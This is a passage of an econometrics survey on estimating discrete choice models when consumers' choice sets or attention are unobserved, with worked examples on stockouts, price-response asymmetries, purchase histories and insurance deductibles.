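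But tastes can change during the day. Suppose a machine's morning customers like doughnuts and its afternoon customers like crisps. If the doughnuts run out at noon, crisp sales will rise afterwards even if nobody switches from doughnuts to crisps. Comparing that afternoon with afternoons when doughnuts were in stock would avoid mistaking this rise for switching. Conlon and Mortimer let the number of customers vary by machine, time and day, but not their tastes, partly because dividing the data further would have left too few customers for each choice set.

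Researchers can also remove products themselves, so that demand doesn't determine when a product is unavailable. In *Effects of Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer removed top-selling products from a set of vending machines and found that many customers switched to other products.

Even a random stockout may not have the same effect as removing the product from view. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) models people whose attention to one option leads them to think of another. A handbag marked "sold out" on a website may remind shoppers of a similar bag that they might not have considered if the first had disappeared from the page. Researchers therefore need to record whether people could still see the out-of-stock product.

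A new product's share can rise without any change in taste, because people may take months to hear about it. Firms also tend to launch products where they expect them to sell. Suppose 10% of customers would buy oat milk in half of a chain's shops, and 2% would in the other half. If the chain stocks it only in the first half, a researcher who generalises from those sales would conclude that 10% of all customers would buy it, when the true figure is 6%.

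Aguirregabiria, Iaria and Sokullu propose a correction in *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit* (2023, revised 2026). They use firms' decisions about where to sell to sort markets into unobserved types, then estimate demand while controlling for how likely a product was to enter each type of market.

Sometimes the researcher does not know which products were available. In *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment*, Liu and Luo study the Chinese tobacco industry, where a monopolist adjusts its range of products when it cannot easily adjust prices. The data do not record this range, so if sales of a brand fall, smokers may like it less, or the monopolist may be offering it in fewer places.

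### When an algorithm chooses the menu

An online platform can choose a different menu for each person. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* gives the example of a delivery app in a city where half the users prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive second sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from. It shows this restaurant to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers.

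| Restaurants shown | Share of all users who see this menu | Choose the first sushi restaurant | Choose the pizzeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sushi restaurant and pizzeria | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Both sushi restaurants and pizzeria | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The expensive restaurant has no effect on the first one's popularity. The first one is nine times as popular on the longer menu because the app shows that menu to people who already prefer sushi. A researcher who didn't know this might think the expensive restaurant made the first one look like good value. The paper proves that sorting people into menus by taste could produce any pattern of choices, even if everyone considers every option on their menu and picks their favourite. The random attention model infers rankings from cases where one option's share falls when another disappears, so it can also give wrong rankings if menus depend on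 tastes.

Knowing how many people saw each menu helps. Of all users, 45% saw the longer menu and chose the first sushi restaurant, so at least 45% would choose it if everyone saw that menu. Another 5% chose it from the shorter menu, and we cannot tell whether they would have preferred the expensive restaurant. Everyone else chose the pizzeria over the first sushi restaurant. Between 45% and 50% of users would therefore choose the first sushi restaurant from the longer menu. Exactly 50% would choose it from the shorter menu, so adding the expensive restaurant cannot have raised the first sushi restaurant's share.

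Data from several cities can narrow such a range to a single number. This requires tastes to differ enough between the cities and the app to use the same rule in all of them. The rule must also depend only on what the app expects each person to choose from a menu, not on the rest of their ranking.

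## Using unequal responses to price changes

Many data sets have no stockouts, advertising records or information about who saw which menu, but most have price changes. In *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that price changes can be enough to separate attention from taste, even if the same price affects both.

### Why the responses should match

In the earlier logit example, adding 10 cents to the cost of either the car or the bus moves about 0.8% of all commuters to the other. The same number of people switch in either case, but that number is about 3% of bus riders and 1% of drivers.

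If the bus fare rises by 10 cents, people who preferred the bus by less than 10 cents switch to the car. If the cost of driving rises by 10 cents instead, people who preferred the car by less than 10 cents switch to the bus. Both groups are almost indifferent between the two options, and for a small price change they are about the same size. This symmetry also holds in the nested and mixed logit models, even when some people care more about money than others. But for any one person, an extra dollar of cost must lower utility by the same amount whichever option it is added to.

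Standard models also predict that if everyone has to pick one of the options, raising every price by the same amount changes nobody's choice. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that if either prediction fails, and people otherwise choose as standard models assume, some of them are not considering every option.

### When a higher price makes people look

Suppose an insurance programme offers two plans. Everyone is in the first, which renews automatically, and 20% of members compare it with the second. Of those who compare, 40% switch, so the rival plan gets 8% of all members. Suppose also that:

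- among members who compare, each $100 difference in premiums moves 24% of them from one plan to the other
- each $100 on the default's premium makes another 10% of all members start comparing, while the rival's premium has no effect on who compares.

These are rates at the current premiums, so they are exact only for small premium changes. The table shows the percentage of all members who move to the rival.

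| Reason for moving to the rival | Default's premium rises, per $100 | Rival's premium falls, per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who already compare change their minds | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Members start comparing and pick the rival | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 8.8 | 4.8 |

The responses match among members who already compare, so the 4-point gap must come from people who have started to look. To turn the gap into a measure of attention, let μ again be the probability of looking, a the share of lookers who choose a given plan, and s that plan's share of all members. The default is plan 0 and the rival is plan j. Then:

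s_j = μ × a_j

ds_j/dp_0 = μ × da_j/dp_0 + dμ/dp_0 × a_j

ds_0/dp_j = μ × da_0/dp_j

Symmetry among the lookers means that da_j/dp_0 equals da_0/dp_j, so subtracting the third line from the second leaves only dμ/dp_0 × a_j. The researcher cannot see a_j, but it equals s_j ÷ μ. Therefore:

(dμ/dp_0) ÷ μ = (ds_j/dp_0 − ds_0/dp_j) ÷ s_j

The left side is the proportional change in attention, or the change in log μ. In the example it is (0.088 − 0.048) ÷ 0.08 = 0.5, so attention grows at a rate of 50% per $100. This is correct, since 10 percentage points is half of 20%. The calculation uses only market shares and their responses to prices.

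Raising both premiums together gives another sign of inattention. If all members considered both plans, adding $100 to each premium would leave the rival's share at 8%. Here the share grows at a rate of 4 percentage points per $100, because more members start comparing the plans and the same fraction of those who compare choose the rival.

The gap can be hard to measure, though. If 1,000 members faced the current premiums, 1,000 faced a higher default premium and 1,000 faced a higher rival premium, a 4-point gap would have a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone.

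### From changes in attention to its level

The proportional change in the share of members who compare plans does not determine the share itself. A proportional increase of 0.5 per $100 could mean that 20% of members compare plans and that share rises by 10 percentage points per $100, or that 60% do and it rises by 30 points.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl offer two ways to estimate the level of attention, μ. The first assumes that everyone would look at the alternatives if the default became expensive enough, so μ would reach 100%. The researcher adds up the proportional changes in attention between the current premium and that point to get the total change in log μ. In the example, this total would be 1.61, which puts current attention at exp(−1.61), or 20%.

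They suggest testing the assumption by checking that responses become symmetric when the default is very expensive. But this symmetry would show only that attention had stopped rising. If it had stopped at 80% because a fifth of members never open their post, the method would estimate current attention at 25% when the true figure was 20%.

Alternatively, the researcher can assume that attention follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used earlier for the distance to a station. Data at two default premiums are then enough, because the proportional growth of attention slows as attention rises, and how fast it slows determines the level of attention. Suppose this growth rate is 0.50 at the current premium and 0.43 at a premium $100 higher. Only a logistic curve with about 20% of members looking now fits both rates. The estimate requires precise data, because a second rate of 0.45 would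 imply 14%, and 0.40 would imply 26%.

Once we know what share of members look, we can calculate the lookers' tastes. The rival has 8% of all members and 20% of members look, so 40% of lookers choose it.

### When each option has its own probability

In the alternative-specific model, a product's price can change how many people notice that product. Suppose all shoppers consider their usual coffee and half also notice a rival. Of those who notice the rival, 60% buy it, so it has 30% of the market. Each one-dollar increase in the rival's price reduces the share of shoppers who notice it by 10 percentage points. Among shoppers who notice both coffees, a one-dollar change in the price difference makes 24% switch products.

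If the rival's price rises, the usual coffee gains 12 points per dollar from shoppers who change their minds and 6 from shoppers who no longer notice the rival. If the usual coffee's price rises, the rival gains only the 12. A shopper who stops noticing the rival behaves as if it had sold out, so the researcher divides the gap by what the usual coffee would gain in a stockout:

proportional fall in consideration = 6 ÷ 30 = 20% per dollar

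This is again correct, because 10 points is a fifth of 50%. But the researcher has to know how people choose when the rival is gone. That requires a stockout of the rival, a price so high that nobody buys it, or a formula to extrapolate from ordinary prices.

To find the level of consideration, researchers again need an extreme value at which everyone considers the product. In the main proof, this extreme is a very high price, which would be odd for the coffee, since fewer people notice it as its price rises. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl mention that an unusually low value may be a more natural starting point in some markets.

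The hybrid model requires both calculations. Comparing pairs of non-default options shows how prices affect whether people notice each one. Any remaining asymmetry in pairs that include the default shows how the default's price affects whether people look at all. Ten options form 45 pairs, but the hybrid model has only ten attention responses to estimate, which leaves 35 restrictions for testing it.

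### A laboratory test

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl checked the method on choices for which they knew the true choice sets. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among ten products from the university bookshop. Each choice offered a random subset of the ten at random prices, and students had to look at the screen for at least ten seconds before choosing. At the end, each student received the product from one randomly drawn choice and the rest of the $25.

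The researchers made expensive products more likely to appear, as a shop might do with its most profitable goods. Five of the ten products also appeared much less often than the others at any given price. The researchers then estimated the students' tastes using models that included the prices and choices but not which products had been on screen. The benchmark is a logit model that also included this information.

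| Estimate | Standard logit | Consideration model, maximum likelihood | Consideration model, fitted to the asymmetries | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $1 on utility | −0.054 | −0.196 | −0.157 | −0.173 |
| Utility of product 1, compared with product 10 | −1.41 | 1.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Effect of $1 on the attention index | – | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

The standard logit model estimated the price effect at less than a third of its true size. High prices made students less likely to choose a product but also made the product more likely to appear on the screen, and the model attributed both effects to taste. It also ranked product 1 sixth out of ten, although students liked it best, because it was one of the products that rarely appeared.

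The consideration model's price estimates were close to the true values under both estimation methods. Its estimates for the rare products were much less precise, and the maximum likelihood estimate for product 1 was about two standard errors too high. An earlier version of *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* reports that conventional models' errors in predicting how demand for one product responds to another's price were on average 2.5 times as large as the consideration model's.

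For the third column, the researchers first fitted a flexible model with 119 parameters, which let rivals' prices affect each product's appeal in any direction. They then looked for the consideration model whose simulated choices came closest to producing the same 119 estimates. They could not reject this model (p = 0.42). They did reject a model with full consideration and a separate price effect for each product, although that model can also produce asymmetries.

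The test shows that the method works on real people's tastes, which need not follow the logit formula. It is less informative about real attention, because the researchers generated the choice sets from the same alternative-specific model that they later estimated. The random choice sets were also unrelated to the students' tastes, and the random prices were unrelated to anything else about the products.

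### Asymmetry without inattention

Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which everyone considers every option, yet responses to price changes are still unequal. In their logit model, leftover money is worth more to people who choose the first option than to people who choose another. A family with a large garden, for example, might get more out of each spare dollar than a family in a flat. Suppose leftover money is worth 50% more with the first option, which has 40% of the market, and the second option has 20%. If the model's other utility weights are 1, the second option's share rises at a rate of 0.12 per unit increase in the first option's price, while the first option's share rises at a rate of 0.08 per unit increase in the second's.

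Everyone was already attentive, but a researcher who treated the first option as a default would calculate (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ 0.20 and wrongly conclude that attention was growing by 20% per unit of price.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that equal price effects require income effects to be small or absent. That is plausible for a $20 product from a bookshop, but less so for a house. In Bhattacharya and Martin's example, people's choices also change with their income when prices stay the same, so researchers can check for such changes. They need changes in income that are unrelated to tastes, since richer people may like different things.

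The spare restrictions can also help, although not all of them would reveal this error. In the default-specific model, every rival plan should give the same figure for the growth of attention. If Bhattacharya and Martin's example had several rivals, they would all give the same wrong figure, so this restriction would hold. The model also implies that the figure should depend only on the default's price, and this restriction would fail because the figure would fall if a rival became cheaper.

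Prices can also be related to unrecorded quality. If an insurer raises the default's premium in the same year that it makes its helpline worse, more members will leave than the premium alone would explain, and the excess will look like attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl say their results still apply if the researcher has a valid instrument, a variable that moves prices but is unrelated to unrecorded quality, but they leave the details of the estimation to future work.

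### Inattention without asymmetry

If 20% of the insurance members compared plans regardless of premiums, both responses in the first table would be 4.8 points, so they would be symmetric even though 80% of members never compared plans.

Bhattacharya and Martin prove this more generally for choice sets that do not change with prices, as long as there are no income effects. Their proof uses the average utility, in dollars, that people get from the best option in their own choice set. When an option's price rises by a small amount, this average falls by that amount times the option's share. Each option's share is therefore minus the slope of this average with respect to the option's price. The order in which two prices change does not affect the average, so the cross-price responses must be equal. This holds even if people who notice an option like it more than others would.

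No test of the same data could rule out full consideration, because a full-consideration model can reproduce such choices exactly, as Bhattacharya and Martin showed with their result on excluded options. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, proves that even a standard model without income effects can reproduce them if prices vary only within a limited range. Symmetric price responses are therefore not evidence for full consideration, even though asymmetric ones can be evidence against it.

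### When attention depends on tastes or on a price limit

The default-specific formula assumes that people who start looking have the same tastes as those who already look. Suppose only 20% of the new lookers would choose the rival plan, compared with 40% of the existing ones. The new lookers may have ignored other plans partly because they were happy with their own. The gap then falls from 4 points to 2, and the researcher estimates that attention grows by 25% per $100 when it actually grows by 50%.

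With several rival plans, this error may show up as different estimates of how fast attention grows, depending on which plan is used. If the people who start looking are unusually fond of one plan, the estimate based on that plan will be higher than the others. Allowing attention to depend on taste would again require finding shifters, which the method was meant to avoid.

The default-specific method still works if some rival plans' premiums prompt people to look beyond their default plan, as long as at least one rival's premium does not.

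People may also ignore anything above a personal price limit, as when online shoppers filter out products over $50. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, explains why Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's theorems do not cover this case. The same limit applies to every product, so someone who considers a $40 product also considers all the cheaper ones, and the products do not enter the choice set independently. Patel studies a choice between one product and buying nothing, where there is no second price to compare. With this kind of outside option, the theorems need at least three alternatives.

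Patel also proves that, in this two-option setting, differences in attention can produce exactly the same choices as differences in taste. Suppose 40% of people buy a product at $10 and 30% buy it at $12. A tenth of people may think it is worth between $10 and $12, or everyone may think it is worth $50 but a tenth ignore products priced above some limit between $10 and $12. The two explanations fit equally well at every price below $50, as long as there are no income effects.

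### When people see the options but not all their features

The models so far assume that consumers know everything relevant about each product they consider. But an online shopper may see the prices of ten laptops in a list and have to open each laptop's page to find out how quickly it will arrive. In the 2020 version of *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, Abaluck and Compiani found that 315 of the 350 articles that had estimated discrete choice models in five leading economics journals since 2015 assumed that people were fully informed. When people are not fully informed, a standard model will usually underestimate how much they care about hidden features, because they cannot respond to a delivery time they have not seen.

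Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2026), in the latest version of *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, correct for this without knowing which pages shoppers opened. They assume that shoppers first open the pages that look most promising in the list, and can only buy a laptop whose page they have opened.

Consider the laptop with the fastest delivery. If a shopper opens its page, any laptop that is better overall must have looked more promising in the list, because it cannot be ahead on delivery. The shopper must therefore have opened that page already. So everyone who looks at the fastest-delivered laptop ends up with the best laptop for them, even if they skip most of the other pages. They are also the only people who respond to its delivery time. (If shoppers expect expensive laptops to arrive sooner, the same argument applies to the laptop whose delivery most exceeds expectations.)

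The researcher measures how strongly this laptop's sales respond to its own delivery time, and then how that response changes when a rival improves. Suppose delivering it a day sooner raises its share by 5 points. The gain falls to 4.4 points if a rival also arrives a day sooner, and to 4.7 if the rival is $10 cheaper instead. The faster rival reduces the gain by 0.6 points and the cheaper one by 0.3, so a day is worth twice as much as $10, or $20. In symbols, with z for the hidden feature, x for the visible one and 1 for the laptop with the fastest delivery:

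taste for z ÷ taste for x = (d²s_1/dz_1dz_j) ÷ (d²s_1/dz_1dx_j)

A standard calculation would directly compare the effects of the rival's delivery time and price on sales. If delivery one day faster by the rival reduced the first laptop's share of sales by 1 point, and a $10 price cut by the rival reduced it by 2, a day would seem to be worth only $5. If everyone had full information and the same tastes, the two methods should agree, so a difference between them is evidence that people are missing some information.

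Abaluck and colleagues tested the method on 196 people who each made 20 choices among three e-books. The books had visible prices and random discounts of up to $10. In 5 of the choices people could see the discounts, and in the other 15 they had to pay between 10 and 50 cents to reveal each one. They revealed 1.5 discounts per choice on average. When the discounts were visible, people gave a dollar of discount the same weight as a dollar of price, as they should. The method recovered these informed tastes from the choices with hidden discounts alone, although the researchers had not controlled the order in which people searched. Abaluck and Compiani reported that a standard logit model underestimated the weight on hidden discounts in their version of the experiment.

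The researchers also applied the method to hotel choices on the travel site Expedia. It correctly identified location as the one feature that people could not see immediately in the search results.

The main version of the method assumes that everyone values the hidden feature equally and that the data include everything people learn from opening a page. If some people do not care about delivery, the standard calculation can give a lower value than the new one even when everyone is fully informed. Abaluck and colleagues therefore propose another check, repeating their calculation with the two laptops' roles reversed. The two answers should agree when everyone is fully informed, even if some people do not care about delivery, but they generally differ when searching takes effort.

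People may also open pages in the order the website lists them. The researchers extend the method to cover this when the data include each product's position. The extension requires further assumptions, including a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The method would still be needed if researchers recorded which pages people opened, because people's tastes affect which pages they open, just as they affect which options they name in surveys.

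The method needs more data than a standard model because it measures how one response changes with another. Even in the simplest case, the researcher must observe choices under at least six combinations of features, compared with three for the standard calculation. The estimates also become very imprecise if the hidden feature has little effect on choices. Abaluck and colleagues therefore recommend the method for large data sets and for features that clearly matter to people, such as test scores when parents choose a school.

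## Estimating or bounding tastes without a model of choice sets

Researchers who only want people's tastes can sometimes avoid estimating how choice sets form. If they see the same person choose several times, they may be able to cancel the unknown choice set out of the logit formula. With only one choice per person, they can still work out which tastes are consistent with the data, as long as they know the smallest number of options anyone considered.

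### Cancelling out the choice set

Suppose a shopper buys one snack a week. Snack A costs $2 in the first week and $3 in the second, while snack B costs $3 and then $2. Each extra dollar lowers utility by 1. Let a and b be the appeal of each snack apart from its price, and let D1 and D2 be the sums of exp(V) over everything in the shopper's choice set in each week. The researcher knows none of these four numbers. The logit model gives the probabilities of the two ways to buy one of each:

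P(A, then B) = [exp(a − 2) ÷ D1] × [exp(b − 2) ÷ D2]

P(B, then A) = [exp(b − 3) ÷ D1] × [exp(a − 3) ÷ D2]

Dividing the first by the second cancels all four unknowns and leaves exp(2), or 7.39. Among shoppers who bought each snack once, 88% should therefore have bought whichever was cheaper each time. A researcher who saw 73% instead would conclude that a dollar lowers utility by only 0.5.

The calculation requires both snacks to have been in the choice set in both weeks. Each purchase shows only that the snack bought was in the set that week, so the researcher has to assume that the choice set was stable.

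Gary Chamberlain devised this comparison in 1980 to cancel out people's lasting preferences for particular options. Crawford and colleagues point out that it also cancels out people's choice sets. They use the term "sufficient set" for any collection of choices that the researcher can build from observed behaviour and be sure the person had available.

Because a and b cancel, the comparison cannot measure tastes for features that never change, such as a snack's flavour. Shoppers who bought the same snack both times also provide no information, like the commuter who drove to work every day.

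Other sufficient sets keep more information. If choice sets are stable, the researcher can assume that everything a shopper ever bought was available each time they made a purchase. If shoppers discover new products but don't forget old ones, the set for each purchase should include only products bought up to that date. The researcher can also combine the choices of people in the same situation, such as children who live on the same street and attend the same school, and so probably have the same fast food outlets nearby.

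Purchase histories can also help researchers who do want to model choice sets, because they rule out every set that lacks something the person bought. If someone has bought three of ten options, the number of possible choice sets falls from 1,023 to 128.

### Chocolate bars bought on the go

Crawford and colleagues used purchase histories to study 532 British women who recorded the snacks they bought while out. The records cover 130,304 occasions between 2009 and 2014. More than 100 chocolate products were on the market at any time. The researchers estimated a separate price weight for each woman under four assumptions about her choice set.

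| Assumed choice set | Average price weight | Average advertising weight |
|---|---|---|
| Every bar sold in that type of shop | −1.78 | 0.168 |
| Bars she had bought so far | −0.92 | 0.054 |
| Bars she had bought in the past 12 months | −0.64 | 0.033 |
| Bars she had bought in the past 11 months | −0.62 | 0.031 |

As in Goeree's computer study, assuming that people considered everything made them seem more sensitive to price. It also made advertising seem more persuasive. With the full list, the estimates implied that a typical increase in exposure to a brand's adverts made a bar worth 52 pence more to the women, when the average bar cost 58 pence. The figure was 28 pence with only the past 12 months of purchases. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the larger figure includes the effect of adverts bringing bars to the women's attention, while the smaller one mostly reflects taste, because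 the women already knew the bars they had bought.

They also tested whether the larger sets were too large. If two sets both lie within a woman's true choice set, the estimates from them should differ only by chance. The price estimates from the full list and from all past purchases differed significantly at the 1% level for 83% of the women. Even the 12-month and 11-month estimates differed significantly for 42%. The researchers concluded that the larger sets often included bars the women were not considering. But a woman could also fail the test if her choices violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the method assumes.

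### When a smaller set is safe to use

In 1978, McFadden showed how to estimate a logit model of where people live using only part of each person's choice set. The researcher uses the chosen home and a sample of the other homes the person could have chosen, a technique called sampling of alternatives.

Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objected that Crawford and colleagues had misstated McFadden's result. They wrote that the researcher could use any subset of the true choice set, but the researcher generally has to correct for how the subset was drawn.

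Suppose someone chooses one of ten homes, and the researcher forms a sample from that home and two of the other nine, picked at random. There are 36 possible pairs, so the probability of getting a given set of three homes is 1/36, whichever of the three the person chose. This equality is called uniform conditioning. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives in multinomial logit* (2021) explains that McFadden's correction for sampling is then the same for every option and cancels out.

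Suppose a researcher studying trips to ten supermarkets always pairs the chosen supermarket with the nearest one. If the person chose the nearest, the researcher adds one of the other nine at random. The pair made up of the nearest supermarket and a particular distant one will then always be sampled for someone who chose that distant one, but only a ninth of the time for someone who chose the nearest. Without a correction, the distant supermarket's utility would look too high by ln(9), or about 2.2. Researchers can make this correction because they know the sampling probabilities. They often prefer unequal sampling when they study destinations, because most places in a random sample would be too far away to be informative.

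With purchase histories, the shopper's own choices determine the sample. In the snack example, a researcher might treat each week as a separate choice between A and B because both are in the shopper's history. Among shoppers who bought both, 88% bought the cheaper snack each week, so the ordinary logit formula would estimate the price weight at 2, twice its true value. The error arises because shoppers who bought A twice have only A in their history and drop out of the comparison. Chamberlain's method avoids this error by comparing two orders of purchase that produce the same history.

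The problem shrinks as histories get longer. Crawford and colleagues tried three kinds of purchase history in the simulations where assuming full consideration biased the estimated slope by up to 57%. All three gave errors of at most 1.3%. People made ten choices from at most five options, so most histories contained nearly every option the person had.

Guevara's later paper, *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proves that purchase histories can work without a correction. The proof likewise relies on having many past choices, as well as on stable options and features. It is not known whether the result holds exactly with few past choices. In the simulations, each of 1,000 people considered 10 of 100 options, and one feature mattered half as much as another. The table shows the average error in the estimate of that ratio.

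| Past choices per person | Features stay the same | Features change each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +4.6% | −13% |
| 10 | +1.8% | −8.8% |
| 20 | +0.8% | −4.8% |
| 40 | +0.8% | −1.0% |

Assuming that everyone considered all 100 options gave an error of 32%. When the features stayed the same, none of the errors was statistically distinguishable from zero. When the features changed, the error nearly disappeared after 40 choices, but only because three-quarters of people had by then chosen every option in their set at least once.

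Even when the features stay the same, a correct ratio between their weights may not be enough. With five past choices, the average estimate of the first feature's weight was 0.185, although the true value was 0.5. Such estimates would show how people trade one feature against another but greatly understate how many would switch if a feature changed.

The researcher can avoid the problem by leaving the choice under study out of the purchase history. Suppose a shopper bought both A and B last month. If today's purchase is one of the two, the logit model gives its probability from A and B alone, even if their prices have changed. If the shopper buys something else, the researcher ignores that purchase. Today's choice cannot affect which set the researcher uses. But this works only if all shoppers have the same taste weights and the unrecorded influences on their choices are independent from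 week to week. Otherwise, the shoppers who bought A and B last month may be the ones who especially like them.

### Working out the choice sets from repeated choices

Repeated choices can also reveal the choice sets themselves. In the first section's example of a town where 80% drive and 20% take the bus, one day's data could not show whether everyone could take the bus or only half could. A second day of data would help if each person's choices were independent from one day to the next.

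| Choices over two days | Everyone has a bus | Half have a bus |
|---|---|---|
| Car both days | 64% | 68% |
| One of each | 32% | 24% |
| Bus both days | 4% | 8% |

*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) proves a general version of this result. A researcher who observes at least three choices per person from a stable choice set can recover how common each choice set is and how people choose from it, without needing the logit formula or a list of the possible sets. The result also allows people with different choice sets to have different tastes.

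The method requires either few possible choice sets or many observed choices per person. With three choices per person and ten brands, it can distinguish at most ten of the 1,023 possible sets. Aguiar and Kashaev applied it to American households' roughly weekly purchases of breakfast cereal. They found that choice sets varied substantially and that ignoring this variation biased the estimated price responses.

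The main weakness is that lasting differences in taste can look like differences in choice sets. If half the town had a bus but hated buses too much to ever take one, the two-day results would be the same as if that half had no bus. Aguiar and Kashaev rule this out by assuming that people sometimes choose each option in their set, and that people with the same set and recorded characteristics have no other lasting differences. They describe an extension that partly relaxes the second assumption.

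### Bounds from a minimum number of options

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan and colleagues need to observe only one choice per person. They assume that each person's choice set contains at least a known number of options, but make no assumption about which options it contains or how it depends on tastes.

Suppose there are three options and everyone considers at least two. A person who misses their favourite must have considered the other two, so they will pick their second choice. Nobody, then, picks the option they rank last. If 70% of people pick option A, at most 30% can rank it last.

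In general, if there are n options and everyone considers at least m of them, each person picks one of their n − m + 1 favourites. For any group of options K, it follows that:

share who choose something in K ≤ share who have something in K among their n − m + 1 favourites

The researcher tries different distributions of tastes, calculates the right-hand side of the inequality for each, and rejects any that violate it for some group at some combination of prices.

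Checking each option's share separately can miss errors in a proposed distribution of tastes. Suppose there are five options and everyone considers at least four, so each person picks one of their top two. A researcher proposes that A and B are the top two for 40% of people and that nobody else has either in their top two. If A and B each have a 30% share, neither share exceeds 40%, but their combined share of 60% does, so the proposal must be wrong.

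The remaining range is "sharp", meaning it contains exactly the distributions of tastes that could have produced the data with some pattern of choice sets. Narrowing it further would require more data or stronger assumptions.

The minimum number of options must be at least two, because if everyone might have only one option, any tastes would fit. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the researcher can let some people have only one option by limiting the probability of this. In the three-option example, suppose each person has up to a 20% chance of having only one option, whatever their tastes. Then up to 37.5% of people could rank A last, instead of 30%.

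### Car insurance deductibles

Barseghyan and colleagues used these bounds to study how strongly people dislike risk. Their data covered 111,890 American households that bought car collision insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000, which is the amount it would pay towards a claim. The researchers knew the prices but not which deductibles each household had considered. Some sales agents may have quoted only a few, and households short of cash may have ignored the high ones. The researchers assumed that each household considered at least three of the five, the largest minimum consistent with the data.

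They measured risk aversion by how much a household would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $100, and the table shows how much more than $100 a household with average risk aversion would pay.

| Assumption about choice sets | Extra payment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| At least three deductibles, with no other restriction | $62–307 |
| At least three, with all sets of the same size equally likely | $115–117 |
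| At least three, with each deductible entering independently | $211–216 |

The last two estimates look precise but are far apart, entirely because they are based on different assumptions about choice sets. The data rejected the assumption that all sets of the same size were equally likely.

Barseghyan and colleagues emphasise the lower end of the first range. Earlier studies that assumed full consideration often found implausibly strong risk aversion. One study of Israeli car insurance implied an extra payment of $267. Under the new bounds, much weaker risk aversion could explain the American choices, and at least a quarter of households may have been almost indifferent to risk. But the range also includes $267, so the bounds do not show that the earlier estimate was too high.

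The evidence that households did not consider every deductible is stronger. When the researchers also assumed that the number of deductibles a household considered was unrelated to its risk aversion, they found that at most 24% of households could have considered all five.

The popularity of the $200 deductible is one reason. In these data, raising the deductible from $100 to $200 reduced the premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. Suppose each step saves $10. The first step adds $100 to the cost of a claim, and the second adds only $50. A household that prefers a $200 deductible to a $100 one should therefore like $250 even better, and a household that prefers $100 has no reason to choose $200. The $200 deductible is almost never the best choice, even for households that dislike risk. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose the $100 and $250 deductibles combined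 (1.1% and 13.7%). A household might have chosen $200 because its agent quoted $200 and $500 but not $250.

Households might also have chosen the $200 deductible by mistake or for some unrecorded reason. When Barseghyan and colleagues added random errors to the model, small errors hardly changed the bounds on risk aversion. But when the errors were typically half as large as the price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data were consistent with nobody disliking risk.

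### Stronger assumptions give a single answer

*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) shows how to replace such a range with a single estimate. It assumes that if one household prefers the safer of two policies, every more risk-averse household does too. It also requires a price that varies across households for reasons unrelated to risk aversion.

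Suppose an insurer offers only a low and a high deductible. Everyone who considers both will choose the low deductible when insurance is very cheap and the high one when it is very expensive. If the low deductible's share falls from 70% to 10% between these extremes, 60% of households must consider both. Each price in between corresponds to one level of risk aversion at which a household would be indifferent between the two deductibles. If the share falls by 15 percentage points between two particular prices, a quarter of households (15 ÷ 60) have risk aversion between the two corresponding levels.

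This simple version requires prices to vary enough to change which deductible each household prefers, without affecting which deductibles it considers. It also requires households that consider both deductibles to have the same tastes as the rest. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle prove that researchers can relax some of these conditions, especially if each option has its own price variation.

They modeled choices of car collision, car comprehensive and home insurance, assuming that each deductible enters the choice set independently. They found that households were strongly risk averse on average but considered low-coverage policies more often than high-coverage ones. In another version of the model, which let consideration depend on risk aversion, risk-neutral households considered each safer policy 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households did. These results are consistent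 with the deductible bounds, which allowed for both strong and weak risk aversion.

### What researchers give up

Avoiding assumptions about choice sets can leave very wide bounds on tastes. In simulations with 101 deductibles, Barseghyan and colleagues found much wider bounds when they assumed that households considered at least 10 deductibles than when they assumed at least 90. The bounds also widened when choice sets depended on risk aversion or prices.

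Knowing how often people consider each set of options can help, but it may not be enough to show which options they like more. Suppose 30% of people consider only A, 10% consider only B and 60% compare the two. If unrecorded influences favour neither option, A has the higher measured utility only when its share is above 60%. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, proves that with three or more options, the same shares can be consistent with opposite rankings. Without more knowledge of the unrecorded influences, ruling this out requires balance conditions on how often people consider each set, and these conditions become more restrictive as the number of options grows.

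Researchers may also know people's tastes but be unable to predict their choices because they don't know which options were available. In the first section's example, the same tastes gave an 88.1% chance of driving when there was no bus and a 66.5% chance when there was one. If a researcher knows that a commuter has used both a car and a bicycle, but not whether a bus was available, either figure could be right. Crawford and colleagues show how to calculate lower and upper limits like these for average choice probabilities and price responses, using the purchase history as the smallest possible choice set and everything on the market as the largest.

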